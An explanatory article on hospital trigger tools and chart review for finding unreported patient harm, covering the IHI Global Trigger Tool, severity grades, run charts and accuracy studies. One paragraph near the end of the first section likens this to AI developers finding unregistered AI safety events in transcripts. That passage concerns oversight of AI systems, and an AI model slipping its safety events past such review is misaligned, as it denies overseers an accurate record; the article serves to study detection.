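# Trigger Tools and Record Review for Finding Unreported Harm, from Hospitals to AI Labs

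## Why incident reports undercount harm

A trigger tool is a list of clues that reviewers use to decide which patient records to read closely. Hospitals use these lists to find and count injuries caused by medical care, including those that nobody reported at the time. The clues, or triggers, are ordinary chart entries such as an order for an antidote, a sharp fall in haemoglobin, or a transfer to intensive care. A trigger gives a nurse or pharmacist a reason to read the pages around it, but doesn't by itself show that anyone was harmed.

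Hospitals need a way to find unreported harm because they learn about harm mainly from incident reports, which are accounts of events that staff file in the organisation's reporting system, by choice or because a rule requires it. All 189 hospitals that answered a survey from inspectors at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had a general system for these reports. The inspectors had also looked for harm themselves, using a modified trigger tool. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) estimated that the hospitals' systems had captured only about 14 percent of it.

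### From event to report

The inspectors reprinted one hospital's report of a fall. At 2:20 p.m. on October 1, 2008, a patient staff had rated at high risk of falling got up unassisted and fell in a bathroom. An employee logged the fall five minutes later. Staff listed a witness and the attending physician, recorded rib pain and a bruise, and graded the injury as minor.

The fall was easier to report than most injuries because it happened at a single moment, someone saw it, and hospital staff know to report falls. In the inspectors' national sample, staff had reported every patient fall but only one of the 17 injuries related to catheters, such as infections and urinary retention.

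An injury leads to a useful incident report only if someone notices the event, recognizes it as harm, considers it reportable, and files a report where the hospital's safety staff will find it. Reporting can fail at any of these steps, and the reasons differ from step to step, so a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Staff most obviously miss harm when it appears late. When inspectors asked hospital administrators to explain each missing report, the administrators attributed 5 percent of all the events to symptoms that appeared only after the patient had gone home. Unless that patient comes back and somebody connects the new illness with the earlier stay, the hospital has nothing to report. Slow harm is also hard to spot on the ward. Administrators worried that their systems drew attention to falls and away from harms like blood clots, which develop over days. Detection also depends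 on whether anyone is looking. Of the 40 events in the sample that reached a reporting system, staff noticed 24 during ordinary care and found the other 16 through checks meant to find problems, such as skin assessments for pressure ulcers.

A nurse can notice a patient's symptoms without thinking of them as harm. Administrators said that staff left 12 percent of all events unreported because they regarded the injury as an expected outcome or side effect, and another 11 percent because the injury was slight or quickly put right. The physicians who reviewed the charts for the inspectors had counted all of these events as harm.

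Staff may also accept that a patient came to harm but believe that the reporting system is for something else, usually mistakes. Administrators said staff did not report 12 percent of events because there was no perceptible error, 9 percent because the event was not on a mandatory reporting list, and 8 percent because the event was so common. None of the 34 hospitals whose administrators the inspectors interviewed kept a list of events that staff had to report. They told staff to report every safety problem and left each person to decide what counted as one. There is similar confusion outside America. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a scoping review, includes a survey of 229 nurses at four Jordanian hospitals. About half thought a medication error should be serious before anyone reports it, and only 53 percent felt confident about what a medication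 error is. In practice it is hard to tell whether staff failed to recognize harm or failed to recognize that an event was reportable. The inspectors put both under one heading, which covered 62 percent of all events, and an administrator guessing at a colleague's reasoning two years later could easily have picked the wrong explanation.

Administrators said that 25 percent of the events were of a kind their staff commonly report but had not reported this time. They suspected that people were short of time or assumed a colleague would do it. Some clinicians do not know how to report. *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents* (Polisena, Gagliardi and colleagues, 2015) covers a survey of 120 American internists in which 41 percent were unfamiliar with their institution's safety process. Of the 40 events that were reported, staff had entered 11 in a department's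 own system, such as an infection tracker, which the hospital's central safety staff could not readily open. One nurse recorded a pressure ulcer in a skin-wound log, and the safety staff learned of it from a summary at the end of the month.

The administrators' account leaves out the reason that staff mention most. Archer, Hull and colleagues (2017), in *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting*, reviewed 110 studies, most of them questionnaires, and counted 748 mentions of barriers to reporting. Fear of the consequences came first, with 161 mentions, and included blame, litigation, the judgement of colleagues and damage to a career. The time and complexity of the process accounted for another 57. These tallies show how often a barrier came up, not how many reports it prevents. Administrators may be reluctant to tell a federal inspector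 that their staff are afraid of them, and frightened staff may find it easier to say that an injury did not look reportable.

### Errors, harm and rates

Much of the undercount comes from treating errors and harm as the same thing. An adverse event is an unintended injury that medical care caused or contributed to, whether or not anyone made an error. An error is a failure in the process of care, and most errors harm nobody.

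Patients can be harmed when no one has made an error, and an error may harm no one. Brennan, Leape and colleagues (1991), in *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients*, give the example of a patient who reacts badly to a properly prescribed drug on first receiving it. This is an unavoidable adverse event. If the patient had a known sensitivity to the drug, the same reaction would be attributed to negligence. In a companion paper from the same study, Leape, Brennan and Laird (1991) identified errors in management for 58 percent of adverse events, while reviewers identified none in the other 42 percent. Staff who use the reporting system only for mistakes will see no reason to report those injuries.

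Most of the errors that staff do report are harmless. *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events* (Griffin and Resar, 2009) cites an estimate that staff report only 10 to 20 percent of errors, and that 90 to 95 percent of those reported cause no harm. The share was lower in England, but still a majority. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) analysed 5.9 million reports that acute hospitals sent to a national database over a decade, and found that 70.3 percent concerned incidents that did the patient no harm. Such reports are useful, since a near miss can expose a weak point before it injures someone. But a hospital can collect thousands of them a year and still have no report for most of its injured patients.

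Trigger tools count harm regardless of fault, so reviewers do not ask whether an injury was preventable. Resar explains in *Reflections on the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) Global Trigger Tool* that preventability is a subjective judgement and that what people judge preventable keeps changing, so a measure that depended on it could not track a hospital's harm over time.

A count of reports is also hard to interpret on its own terms. Write *N* for the number of adverse events in a year and *c* for the share of them that staff report. The number of reports of adverse events is then

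*R* = *c* × *N*

and a hospital that relies on reports knows only *R*. Suppose it had 100 such reports last year and 150 this year. Harm may have risen from 1,000 events to 1,500, with staff reporting one in ten throughout. Or harm may have stayed at 1,000 while staff began to report 15 percent of it. Harm could even have fallen to 750 events, with staff now reporting one in five, in which case the hospital became safer while its figures got worse. Ten of the 34 administrators told the inspectors that they had difficulty interpreting their own data, and gave a rise in reports of one type of event as a case in point.

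Acute hospitals in England sent 66,931 incident reports to the national database between 2003 and 2005, when it was new, and 1,093,091 in a single year by 2013. Howell and colleagues attribute the growth to government emphasis on safety and to front-line staff's willingness to provide information, so it does not measure how much more dangerous the hospitals became.

The usual remedy for a bare count is to divide it by some measure of exposure, such as 1,000 days of patient care or 100 admissions. The resulting rate corrects for a large hospital having more injuries than an equally safe small one, but it does not correct for *c*. Regulators in England considered reports per admission when they judged hospitals, and Howell and colleagues tested whether this rate was a good measure of safety. Across hospital trusts (the organisations that run hospitals in the English health service), it had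 practically no correlation with risk-adjusted mortality. It was somewhat higher where staff said in a national survey that their trust encouraged reporting, and somewhat lower where they said that it punished people involved in incidents. These correlations were weak, 0.26 at the strongest, and mortality reflects a great deal besides injuries from care, so the study cannot rule out that reporting rates carry some information about safety. Howell and colleagues nonetheless concluded that nobody should use reporting rates to assess safety, which seems right because a rate may be low either because a hospital is safe or because its staff are afraid to report.

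### Reading the records instead

To separate *c* from *N*, somebody has to count adverse events without depending on anyone's decision to report them. In record review, reviewers look for these events in records made for other purposes, here the patient's chart. Staff write down the low blood sugar, the antidote and the transfer because the next shift needs to know, even if it never occurs to them that the patient was harmed. A reviewer can therefore find events that went unreported because staff did not see harm, did not think it reportable or did not file a report. Record review can recover only some of the events that staff did not notice, because a reviewer can make a connection they missed only from signs that somebody recorded. A symptom that began at home after discharge may leave no trace in the chart.

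Large record reviews began in the United States with an interest in malpractice and compensation. The California Medical Association sponsored one that used a convenience sample of 20,864 records. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, reported by Brennan and colleagues, improved on it by drawing records at random from 51 hospitals in New York State. Nurses and medical-records analysts first screened each record against set criteria. Two physicians then independently read each flagged record and graded their confidence that medical care had caused an injury. The results are based on 30,121 records from 1984, of which the physicians read 7,743. Adverse events occurred in 3.7 percent of hospitalisations, which implied 98,609 adverse events statewide that year and 13,451 patients who died at least partly as a result of one.

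Those figures are rates with a known denominator, which incident reports could not have supplied. They are also conservative, because the study counted an injury only if it prolonged the stay or left the patient disabled at discharge. A painful reaction that cleared up in an afternoon would not have qualified. The method suited a research project, but having two physicians review each flagged record made it too expensive for a hospital that wanted a figure every month.

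Sharek (2012), in *The Emergence of the Trigger Tool as the Premier Measurement Strategy*, lists "unfocused review of charts" among the drawbacks of this older approach. That is a little unfair to the Harvard study, which already had two stages: a quick first screen of many records, then expert judgment of those it flagged. The two approaches differ mainly in what the screeners look for. Criteria in studies like Harvard's can be very broad. A Dutch list from 2005, reproduced in *Direct medical costs of adverse events in Dutch hospitals*, includes unexpected death, inappropriate discharge and "any other undesirable outcome", and a nurse has to know the case fairly well to apply that last one. Most triggers are narrower and quicker to find, such as a blood-clotting result above a fixed number, which takes no judgment to identify.

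The drug-safety researcher Hershel Jick introduced the concept of a trigger in 1974, as a clue in the medical record that might point to an adverse event. David Classen, a physician, later automated the search for triggers. His system used a hospital's computers to flag orders for antidotes and certain other drugs, abrupt orders to stop a drug, and abnormal laboratory values. Every day a pharmacist received a list of the flagged patients and checked their charts while they were still in the hospital. The pharmacist was essential because triggers are ambiguous. Diphenhydramine, for example, is an antihistamine that treats allergic reactions to other drugs, but doctors also order it to help patients sleep.

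Few hospitals had the computers or programmers for this, so the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a non-profit organisation in Massachusetts, developed a version that people could apply by hand to paper charts, at first only for harm from medication. Griffin and Resar date this version to 1999, but elsewhere in the same paper credit it to a group that IHI formed in May 2000. Versions for intensive care, surgery and childbirth followed. In late 2003 IHI combined these versions into the Global Trigger Tool. Reviewers using it check small random samples of adult inpatient records against a fixed list of triggers for any kind of physical harm. By 2009 hundreds of hospitals in several countries were using it.

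Companies that develop AI systems, like hospitals, keep detailed records but rely on someone or something to raise an incident, in their case an employee, a user or an automated monitor. Their records include transcripts, which store the inputs, outputs, visible reasoning and tool use of a single run or conversation. An AI safety event is an act or failure of an AI system, or of the controls around it, that caused harm or broke a safety limit and that the developer's own rules treat as an incident. An organisation's incident register is the full set of events it has on file as incidents. A safety event can be missing from the register for the same reasons as a catheter infection: nobody notices it, nobody thinks it harmful or worth reporting, or the note ends up in a team's private channel. Developers' large searches of their own logs in 2026 made it natural to ask whether a method built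 for patient charts could estimate how many safety events never reach the register.

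## How a Global Trigger Tool review works

IHI still offers hospitals the 2009 edition of the Global Trigger Tool instructions, written by Griffin and Resar. A hospital that follows them needs two reviewers with clinical backgrounds, usually experienced nurses, and a physician. Every two weeks, both reviewers go through the same ten patient records, which takes each at least three hours. The physician then spends about half an hour making the final decisions on their findings. The team ends up with a handful of adverse events, which the hospital converts into a rate and plots on a chart.

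The review is meant to estimate how often patients come to harm and whether that rate is changing. Griffin and Resar state that the tool will not find every event. Some of their rules, such as stopping partway through a thick chart, would make no sense if finding every event were the goal.

### Drawing the sample

Reviewers work from closed records, meaning the patient has left and staff have finished the discharge summary and diagnosis codes. The patient must be at least 18 and have spent at least 24 hours in the hospital as an inpatient. Griffin and Resar exclude psychiatric and rehabilitation patients because IHI has defined no triggers for them.

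The hospital draws ten records from patients discharged in the first half of a month and ten from those discharged in the second half, plus a few spares in case a record doesn't qualify. *Adverse events identified by a trigger tool as indicators of patient safety* (Pierdevara, Porcel-Gálvez and Eiras, 2025) describes a similar method in four Portuguese medical wards, drawing 12 records per ward each month and holding two in reserve. Patients must have been discharged more than 30 days before the review, because readmission within 30 days is a trigger and the reviewers need to see whether it happened. A team that meets in December, for example, reads charts from October.

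Every eligible record should have an equal chance of selection. Griffin and Resar suggest taking every tenth name from a list of discharges that includes patients who died. They also suggest picking a random digit from 1 to 9 and taking records whose numbers end in it. This second method falls slightly short of their own standard because it never selects records ending in 0. The omission probably matters little, since the last digit of a record number should be unrelated to how ill the patient was, but including 0 would be easy.

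Ten records is a very small sample. A hospital with more staff can read up to 40 a month, but Griffin and Resar see little benefit in reading more than that.

### Twenty minutes per chart

Reviewers look for triggers in the parts of a chart where they are easiest to find, rather than reading it from front to back. They begin with the discharge codes, where trained coders note infections and complications, then go on to the discharge summary, the record of medications given, the laboratory results and the prescribers' orders. If the patient had surgery, the operative record comes next. The nursing notes and the physicians' progress notes come last, so a reviewer who runs out of time on a thick chart has at least seen the summary, medications and laboratory results.

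Reviewers spend at most 20 minutes on each chart, however thick it is. IHI introduced the limit because reviewers in the first tests tended to choose the thin, easy charts, which belong to patients with short stays. A sample of those charts is no longer random, and it would probably make the hospital look safer than it is. Pierdevara and colleagues found that length of stay was the main predictor of whether a patient suffered an adverse event. With the limit, a chart from a two-month stay takes no more time to review than one from a weekend, so reviewers have no reason to skip it.

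Because of the time limit on each chart, reviewers will miss some events in the thick ones. This is acceptable if they miss about the same share every time. It is more of a problem if patients start staying longer, because reviewers will then see a smaller part of each stay.

Researchers often relax the time limit. Pierdevara and colleagues' reviews took 27.4 minutes on average, against the 10 to 15 that Griffin and Resar expect of an experienced reviewer. Wolf, Verri and colleagues (2025) removed the limit altogether in *Detection of adverse events in older adults undergoing surgery*, a study of 174 patients aged 70 or over at a German university hospital. Each chart took them roughly 60 to 90 minutes, and at most three hours. That is reasonable for a single study that aims for a full count of adverse events, but at that pace a reviewer would need 10 to 15 hours for each fortnight's ten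 charts.

### What the triggers point to

The tool has 53 triggers in six modules. Reviewers apply the Cares module (15 triggers for general care) and the Medication module (13) to every chart. They use the Surgical (11), Intensive Care (4), Perinatal (8) and Emergency Department (2) modules only for patients who received that kind of care. IHI's *Introduction to Trigger Tools for Identifying Adverse Events* suggests that a hospital working on one problem, such as harm from drugs, can use a single module.

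IHI chose triggers for the events that occur most often and do the most harm, and tested them in hundreds of hospitals. It left out many plausible triggers, including the use of protamine, which reverses the blood thinner heparin, because a complete list would be too long to use. The table lists eight of the 53 triggers.

| Trigger | What it may point to | When it is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
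| INR above 6 | Bleeding from too much anticoagulant | The patient has no bleeding or bruising |
| Vitamin K | Bleeding in a patient whose blood clots too slowly | Doctors corrected the blood test before any harm occurred |
| Naloxone, which reverses opioids | An excessive dose of a painkiller in hospital | The patient had misused drugs or taken an overdose |
| Haemoglobin down by 25 percent or more | Bleeding after surgery or from an anticoagulant | The patient's disease caused the fall |
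| Glucose below 50 mg/dl | Too much insulin or another diabetes drug | The patient had no symptoms |
| Abrupt medication stop | A bad reaction to the drug | The doctor switched from a drip to tablets |
| Transfer to a higher level of care | Over-sedation, or a blood clot in the lung after surgery | The illness got worse by itself |
| Readmission within 30 days | A wound infection or clot that appeared at home | The new illness is unrelated to the earlier care |

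INR stands for international normalized ratio, a measure of how slowly blood clots. Cleveland Clinic gives a normal range of 0.8 to 1.1, or 2 to 3 for people taking the anticoagulant warfarin. A result above 6 means the blood is clotting far more slowly than intended. The exact cut-off is a choice, and IHI's (2008) UK edition sets it at 5, so a result of 5.5 would be a trigger in the UK but not in the United States.

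When reviewers find a trigger, they read the notes and orders from around the same time, decide whether the patient came to harm, and move on. Griffin and Resar tell them to read only the pertinent portions of the chart, and a 20-minute limit leaves little time for more. PSNet's *Triggers and Trigger Tools* (2019), a primer funded by the US government, instead describes reviewers as going through the entire chart at this point. Most triggers do not lead reviewers to find harm, but a few, such as an infection acquired in the hospital or a severe tear in childbirth, are adverse events by definition.

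Reviewers also count any harm they find without a trigger, perhaps in the discharge summary or by chance while reading the record. Resar puts this at 20 percent of the harm that reviews find, and Wolf and colleagues found a similar share, 60 of 348 events. One injury can also set off several triggers. Wolf and colleagues recorded 551 positive triggers, many of which came from the same events.

For this reason, hospitals report events and never triggers. Griffin and Resar seem too confident in inferring that a hospital can change its trigger list without affecting its figures. If triggers lead reviewers to most of the harm they find, a better list should lead them to more, and the rate would rise even though care had not changed. Wolf and colleagues added a trigger for new confusion, which the standard list lacks, and found it 36 times in 174 patients.

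Hospitals with electronic records can search by computer for the drug and laboratory triggers. Griffin and Resar advise them to draw the random sample first and search only those records. They add that reviewers need not look for triggers that the computer did not find. This saves time, but a reviewer who skips a chart because the computer found nothing will miss any harm in it that had no trigger. Some triggers appear only in free text, such as a nurse's remark that a patient was too drowsy for physiotherapy.

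### What counts as harm

Reviewers count an injury as an adverse event only if it was physical and led to extra monitoring, treatment or time in hospital, or to death. Griffin and Resar suggest that reviewers first ask, "Would you be happy if the event happened to you?" If the answer is no, reviewers ask whether the injury came from the treatment or from the disease, and whether it was an intended result of care, such as a surgical scar.

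The definition excludes psychological harm and, as far as possible, harm from care that the patient should have received but did not. In Griffin and Resar's example, reviewers count a stroke caused by an anticoagulant that made the brain bleed, but not a stroke that occurred after doctors failed to treat high blood pressure, even though the second patient may well have had worse care. Resar argues that a single chart almost never contains the evidence needed to establish an omission, and that looking for omissions is very accusatory. Reviewers who notice an omission can refer it to somebody else in the hospital, but it does not enter the rate.

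In other respects the definition of harm is wider than clinicians might expect. In one IHI training chart, a woman developed a large haematoma, a collection of blood, after an operation on an ovarian cyst. This counts as harm even if her surgeon had warned her of the risk and could not have prevented it. In another, a man was admitted with a blood clot in his lung after earlier prostate surgery. The hospital that admitted him counts the event, wherever he had the surgery, because the tool measures what happened to the patient. According to Griffin and Resar, fewer than 10 percent of the events reviewers find were present on admission, but they can still change a hospital's rate. The rate at Missouri Baptist Medical Center in St. Louis rose from 20.5 events per 1,000 patient days in 2007 to 31 in 2008, and the hospital traced the increase to events that had occurred before patients arrived.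 Marking these events would help hospitals explain such increases.

Reviewers don't judge whether an event was preventable, partly because ideas of what is preventable keep changing. IHI's UK edition also warns that arguments about preventability often get in the way of working out what caused the event. A hospital can take up the question later, when it decides what to fix. Many researchers have used trigger tools to estimate preventable harm, but PSNet cautions that reviewers agree only moderately about which events were preventable.

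Reviewers then grade the severity of each event with a letter from E to I:

- E: temporary harm that required an intervention
- F: temporary harm that caused a hospital admission or prolonged one
- G: permanent harm
- H: harm that required an intervention to sustain life
- I: death, if the event contributed to it

The scale starts at E because IHI adapted it from an index of medication errors. The US council that maintains the index, NCC MERP (2022), uses A to D for errors that harm nobody. IHI dropped those four categories and removed the word "error" from the rest. It also narrowed the definition of harm, which in the council's index includes emotional and psychological harm. An event can be an H without first meeting the tests for F or G. For H, experienced reviewers ask whether the patient would have died without treatment within about an hour. Without that time limit, almost any antibiotic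 would count as lifesaving.

The scale does not quite fit the definition. An injury that needed only extra monitoring meets the definition, but even E, the lowest category for harm, requires an intervention, so no category covers it. Wolf and colleagues reused categories C and D for harm that needed no intervention, and put 68 of their 348 events there. A team using the standard scale would have left out those events, nearly a fifth of the total.

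Deciding whether an event belongs in category E takes a good deal of judgement. Griffin and Resar would not count one or two bouts of vomiting that respond to treatment, but would almost always count nausea that lasts a day or more despite treatment. For cases in between, each team sets its own rule and tries to apply it consistently.

### One patient, from trigger to verdict

Suppose a 76-year-old woman who takes warfarin for an irregular heartbeat comes into hospital with pneumonia. Her antibiotic strengthens the effect of the warfarin, and on the fourth day her INR reaches 7.2. A doctor stops the warfarin and gives her vitamin K. Two months later, her chart is one of the ten in the sample.

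The discharge summary covers only the pneumonia. The first reviewer finds the vitamin K in the medication record, then the INR in the laboratory results, and ticks both triggers on the worksheet. Neither trigger is itself an adverse event, so the reviewer checks the later blood tests and the notes for signs of bleeding.

In one version of the story, she has no signs of bleeding. Her haemoglobin is steady, no nurse mentions a bruise, and she goes home on the sixth day. The reviewer records no event and looks for other triggers. Hospital staff sometimes object because nobody meant her INR to go so high and she was plainly in danger. Griffin and Resar reply that a state with the potential for harm "is not harm itself".

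In the other version, a nurse notes black stools on the fifth day, a sign of bleeding in the gut. The patient's haemoglobin falls from 12.5 to 9.0 grams per decilitre, a drop of 28 percent, and she receives two units of blood. She goes home on the ninth day. The fall in haemoglobin and the transfusion are both on the trigger list, which brings her chart to at least four triggers, but the reviewer counts one event because they all belong to the same bleed.

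The second reviewer has read the same chart separately. Griffin and Resar want two reviewers for every record because they notice different things, and they estimate that one reviewer alone catches about 75 percent of events. Here both found the bleed, but one graded it E because it needed a transfusion, and the other graded it F because it seems to have lengthened the patient's stay. They meet, find a progress note saying that the team kept her in to watch for more bleeding, and agree on F. They enter the event on a summary sheet, with its triggers and the length of her stay.

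The physician reads the summary sheet, not the chart, and might ask whether the pneumonia would have kept the patient in hospital anyway. The reviewers have the chart at hand for such questions. They point to the progress note, and the grade stands. If the physician had disagreed, the reviewers would have had to change the grade, because the physician makes the final decision on the number of events and their severity.

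Using the physician this way keeps the cost down, but the physician is unlikely to notice anything both reviewers overlooked. Pierdevara and colleagues went further and called in a physician only when their two nurses could not agree, so nobody would have corrected the nurses if both misread a chart in the same way.

The procedure depends on people making these judgements consistently from month to month. New reviewers and the physician train together on five sample charts from IHI, with no time limit, then practise on charts from their own hospital and discard the results. Griffin and Resar advise hospitals to keep the same people for at least a year and to overlap their terms. They also recommend a monthly meeting to discuss the events and resolve differences.

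### Three rates from ten charts

Say the patient who bled was one of ten, and that their stays add up to 52 days. A man who had bowel surgery developed a haematoma that prolonged his stay, as well as two days of severe nausea, which makes two events. A third patient fell on the ward and needed stitches. The other seven came to no harm that the reviewers could find. There were therefore four events in three patients, and the hospital can express them in three ways:

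- Events per 1,000 patient days: 4 ÷ 52 × 1,000 = 77
- Events per 100 admissions: 4 ÷ 10 × 100 = 40
- Percent of admissions with an event: 3 ÷ 10 × 100 = 30

Griffin and Resar report that hospitals typically find about 90 adverse events per 1,000 patient days, or 40 per 100 admissions, and that 30 to 35 percent of admissions have at least one.

Griffin and Resar recommend the first rate for tracking harm over time. It accounts for exposure, since patients who stay longer have more opportunity to be injured. But it can change even when the amount of harm stays the same. If the same ten patients had suffered the same four events but gone home sooner, after a total of 40 days, the rate would have been 100. A hospital that shortens its stays could therefore appear to become more dangerous.

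Events per 100 admissions would not change in that case, and hospital leaders find this measure easier to grasp. The percentage of admissions with an event is the simplest to explain to a lay board, but it doesn't show how many patients were injured more than once. Among Wolf and colleagues' patients, 75 percent had at least one event, and the average was two events per patient in the study.

One judgement can make a large difference in a sample this small. If the reviewers had missed the bleed, the results would have been 58 events per 1,000 patient days, 30 events per 100 admissions, and 20 percent of admissions with an event.

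### The run chart

Chance also moves the figures a good deal. If harmful events occur at random at a steady rate of 40 per 100 admissions, a sample of ten charts will contain four on average, but about one sample in five will contain fewer than two or more than six. A rise from one fortnight to the next therefore means very little, and Griffin and Resar have hospitals plot the results on a run chart. The horizontal axis shows time in two-week steps, and the vertical axis shows events per 1,000 patient days.

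According to the tool's guidance, hospitals should not draw conclusions from fewer than 12 data points, which take about six months to collect, and experienced hospitals prefer 24. IHI's UK edition claims that after about 12 samples the average will be within 4 percent of what a much larger sample would show. That is hard to believe, because 12 samples cover only 120 charts and, at the usual rate, about 48 events. A count of 48 typically varies by about seven, or 14 percent, through chance alone. Reducing the typical error to 4 percent would require more than 600 events, which would take over six years to collect at 20 charts a month.

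The same arithmetic helps explain why new users sometimes complete two reviews and find no adverse events. Griffin and Resar suggest that either the small sample happened to contain none, or the reviewers overlooked category E events because they think of them as normal risks of treatment. If 30 percent of admissions involve an event, the chance of drawing 20 charts without one is less than one in a thousand, so the reviewers are almost certainly missing events.

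Finding a real change on the chart takes some rules. Perla, Provost and Murray, in *The run chart*, recommend drawing a horizontal line at the median, the value that half the points lie above and half below, and looking for patterns that chance would seldom produce:

- A shift: six or more points in a row on the same side of the median.
- A trend: five or more points in a row that all rise or all fall.
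- Too few or too many runs, a run being an unbroken series of points on one side of the line. With 24 points, fewer than 8 runs or more than 18 would be suspicious.
- A point so far from the others that anyone looking at the chart would call it unusual.

The rules for shifts and runs need more than ten points. Once the first stretch of data shows no such pattern, Perla and colleagues advise keeping its median as a fixed line and comparing later points with it. Suppose a hospital with a median of 80 events per 1,000 patient days introduces a new procedure for warfarin. Six results in a row below 80 would suggest that harm really had fallen, but they would take three months to collect and would not show that the warfarin procedure was responsible.

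Perla and colleagues illustrate why the order of the points matters. In their example, three hospital units each try to shorten a process, and the average time in each falls from 70 minutes to 30 after the change. A statistical test on the averages gives the same impressive result for all three. Plotted in order, the times show a lasting improvement in the first unit. In the second, times were already falling before the change, and in the third the improvement did not last.

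A run chart compares a hospital's harm rate with its own past rates. Griffin and Resar warn against using the rates to rank hospitals, because review teams differ in skill and in how they apply the rules. They assume that a team's bias stays roughly the same from year to year, so it should distort the level of the line more than its direction. That assumption is weakest when the team changes. If a hospital replaces both reviewers in the same month and its rate then drops, it cannot tell from the run chart whether patients are safer or the new reviewers are finding less of the harm.

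## How accurate trigger reviews are

A run chart can track a hospital's harm only if reviewers keep finding about the same share of it. The size of the share also matters, because a hospital whose reviewers find half the harm will underestimate the total by half. Supporters of the Global Trigger Tool often put the share at 90 percent. For that figure, Resar cited a personal communication from Brent James, an executive at a Utah hospital group. James later co-wrote the study that people now cite for it, Classen, Resar and colleagues' *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (2011).

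### Where the 90 percent comes from

Classen and colleagues randomly selected 795 adult records from October 2004 at three large US teaching hospitals and looked for harm in three ways. Four non-physician reviewers and two physicians applied the Global Trigger Tool to every record. A computer ran the Patient Safety Indicators, a federal set of rules for spotting injuries in hospitals' discharge codes. The third source was the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems. The trigger reviewers found 354 adverse events, compared with 35 from the discharge codes and 4 from voluntary reports. Classen and colleagues report a total of 393 events, of which the trigger reviewers found 90 percent.

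A method's sensitivity is the share of true events that it finds, so the tool's sensitivity is 90 percent only if 393 is the true number of events. The 393 is the sum of the three methods' counts. Sharek instead describes it as the number of events that expert chart review detected, which would make the comparison a fair test. The counts also add up to the total at every grade of severity. Of the eight deaths, for example, four came from the trigger reviewers and four from the codes. Classen and colleagues report no event that two methods found.

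Each event was probably counted in only one column, even if more than one method had found it. If no event was found by more than one method, the trigger reviewers missed all 39 events that the codes and reports picked up, including half the deaths. That is unlikely for reviewers who catch nine events in ten, especially since discharge codes are the first thing they read. The codes and reports may therefore have picked up more than 35 and 4 events, and the published tables don't show how many more.

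On either reading, the tool itself found nine-tenths of the events it was scored against. The total leaves out any event that all three methods missed. If the charts held another 200 such events, the tool's real sensitivity would be 354 out of 593, or 60 percent, but the published figure would still be 90 percent. The figure would not reveal overcounting either, since it would have risen to 92 percent if the reviewers had accepted another 100 doubtful injuries as harm.

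This problem makes the tool look more accurate than it is. The conclusion that reports miss most harm still looks sound, because finding more unreported harm would only lower the share that was reported. Other trigger studies also support it. The New Zealand Health Quality & Safety Commission's *The global trigger tool* (2016), a review of 148 studies, describes several. In the largest from a single health system, Kennerly and colleagues (2014) reviewed 9,017 records from eight US hospitals over five years. They found 38 events per 100 admissions, and voluntary reports captured fewer than 5 percent of them. The share was 6.3 percent at a Swedish hospital, and staff in an Australian children's intensive care unit had reported four of 90 events.

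Classen and colleagues also wrote that the tool found at least ten times more "confirmed, serious events" than the other methods, which is harder to accept. Of the tool's 354 events, 204 were in category E, the mildest. Of the 33 events that caused permanent harm, required a life-saving intervention or contributed to a death, the trigger reviewers found 26, the codes five and the reports two. The reviewers therefore found about five times as many of these events as the codes did, though the numbers are very small.

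Classen and colleagues did have a separate check at one hospital, where a local team led by physicians read the sampled patients' complete records, including their care outside that one stay. Against this reading, the trigger review identified 94.9 percent of the patients with an adverse event and flagged nobody without one. The Patient Safety Indicators identified 5.8 percent of the harmed patients, and voluntary reports identified none. This is much better evidence than the 90 percent figure, though it counts patients and not events, so someone with three injuries counts as found once reviewers spot one of them. It is surprising that the review flagged no unharmed patients, given how often reviewers disagree in other studies. IHI paid for part of the work, and Classen and his colleagues all had some affiliation with it.

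Codes sometimes find more harm than this. Classen and colleagues tried a wider set at the same hospital, and it identified 46.6 percent of harmed patients. *Validating adverse events in administrative healthcare data in Ireland* gives a figure of 38.1 percent for Irish coding data, measured against chart review.

### Two teams, the same charts

Unbeck, Schildmeijer and colleagues (2013), in *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?*, gave the same 350 orthopaedic records from a Swedish university hospital to two teams. One used the Global Trigger Tool. The other used the older Harvard approach, in which a nurse reads the record against 18 broad criteria, but also counted minor injuries that the original Harvard study would have ignored. Together the teams found 160 adverse events. The Harvard-style team found 151 of them (94 percent), and the trigger team found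 99 (62 percent).

Unbeck and colleagues then showed the trigger team's physicians 43 events their team had missed. The physicians agreed that 38 of them were adverse events, which raised the team's total to 137, or 86 percent. So most of the gap came from oversight rather than disagreement about what counts as harm. The missed events were mostly temporary, such as urinary retention, infected wounds and pressure ulcers, but two were permanent.

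The comparison was slightly unfair to the trigger tool. Its team had less experience of orthopaedics and of the hospital's computer system, and only one nurse screened each record instead of two. Griffin and Resar expect a single reviewer to catch only about 75 percent of events. Even so, the nurse using triggers took a median of eight minutes per record and the nurse using broad criteria took three, although IHI designed the trigger method to save time.

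Sharek, Parry and colleagues (2011) tested the tool on 202 records from ten hospitals in North Carolina. According to the Health Quality & Safety Commission, the hospitals' own reviewers had a sensitivity of 49 percent and an outside team 34 percent, measured against an expert group's findings. Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson (2025), in *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients*, calculate an average sensitivity of 86.6 percent. That is a simple mean from the studies that reported such figures, about ten of the 75 that had used the tool, and each study had its own standard for what counted as a true event. A hospital that assumes its reviewers find most of the harm is probably right, but it has no good basis for precisely adjusting its count for the harm they miss.

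### How far reviewers agree

Part of the trouble is that clinicians disagree about harm. Researchers usually measure this with kappa, which compares the agreement between two reviewers with the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between reviewers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 charts, each finds harm in 30, and they agree on 80. If each had picked 30 charts at random, they would still have agreed on about 58, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or 0.52. Each reviewer found harm in 30 charts, but only 20 of those were the same.

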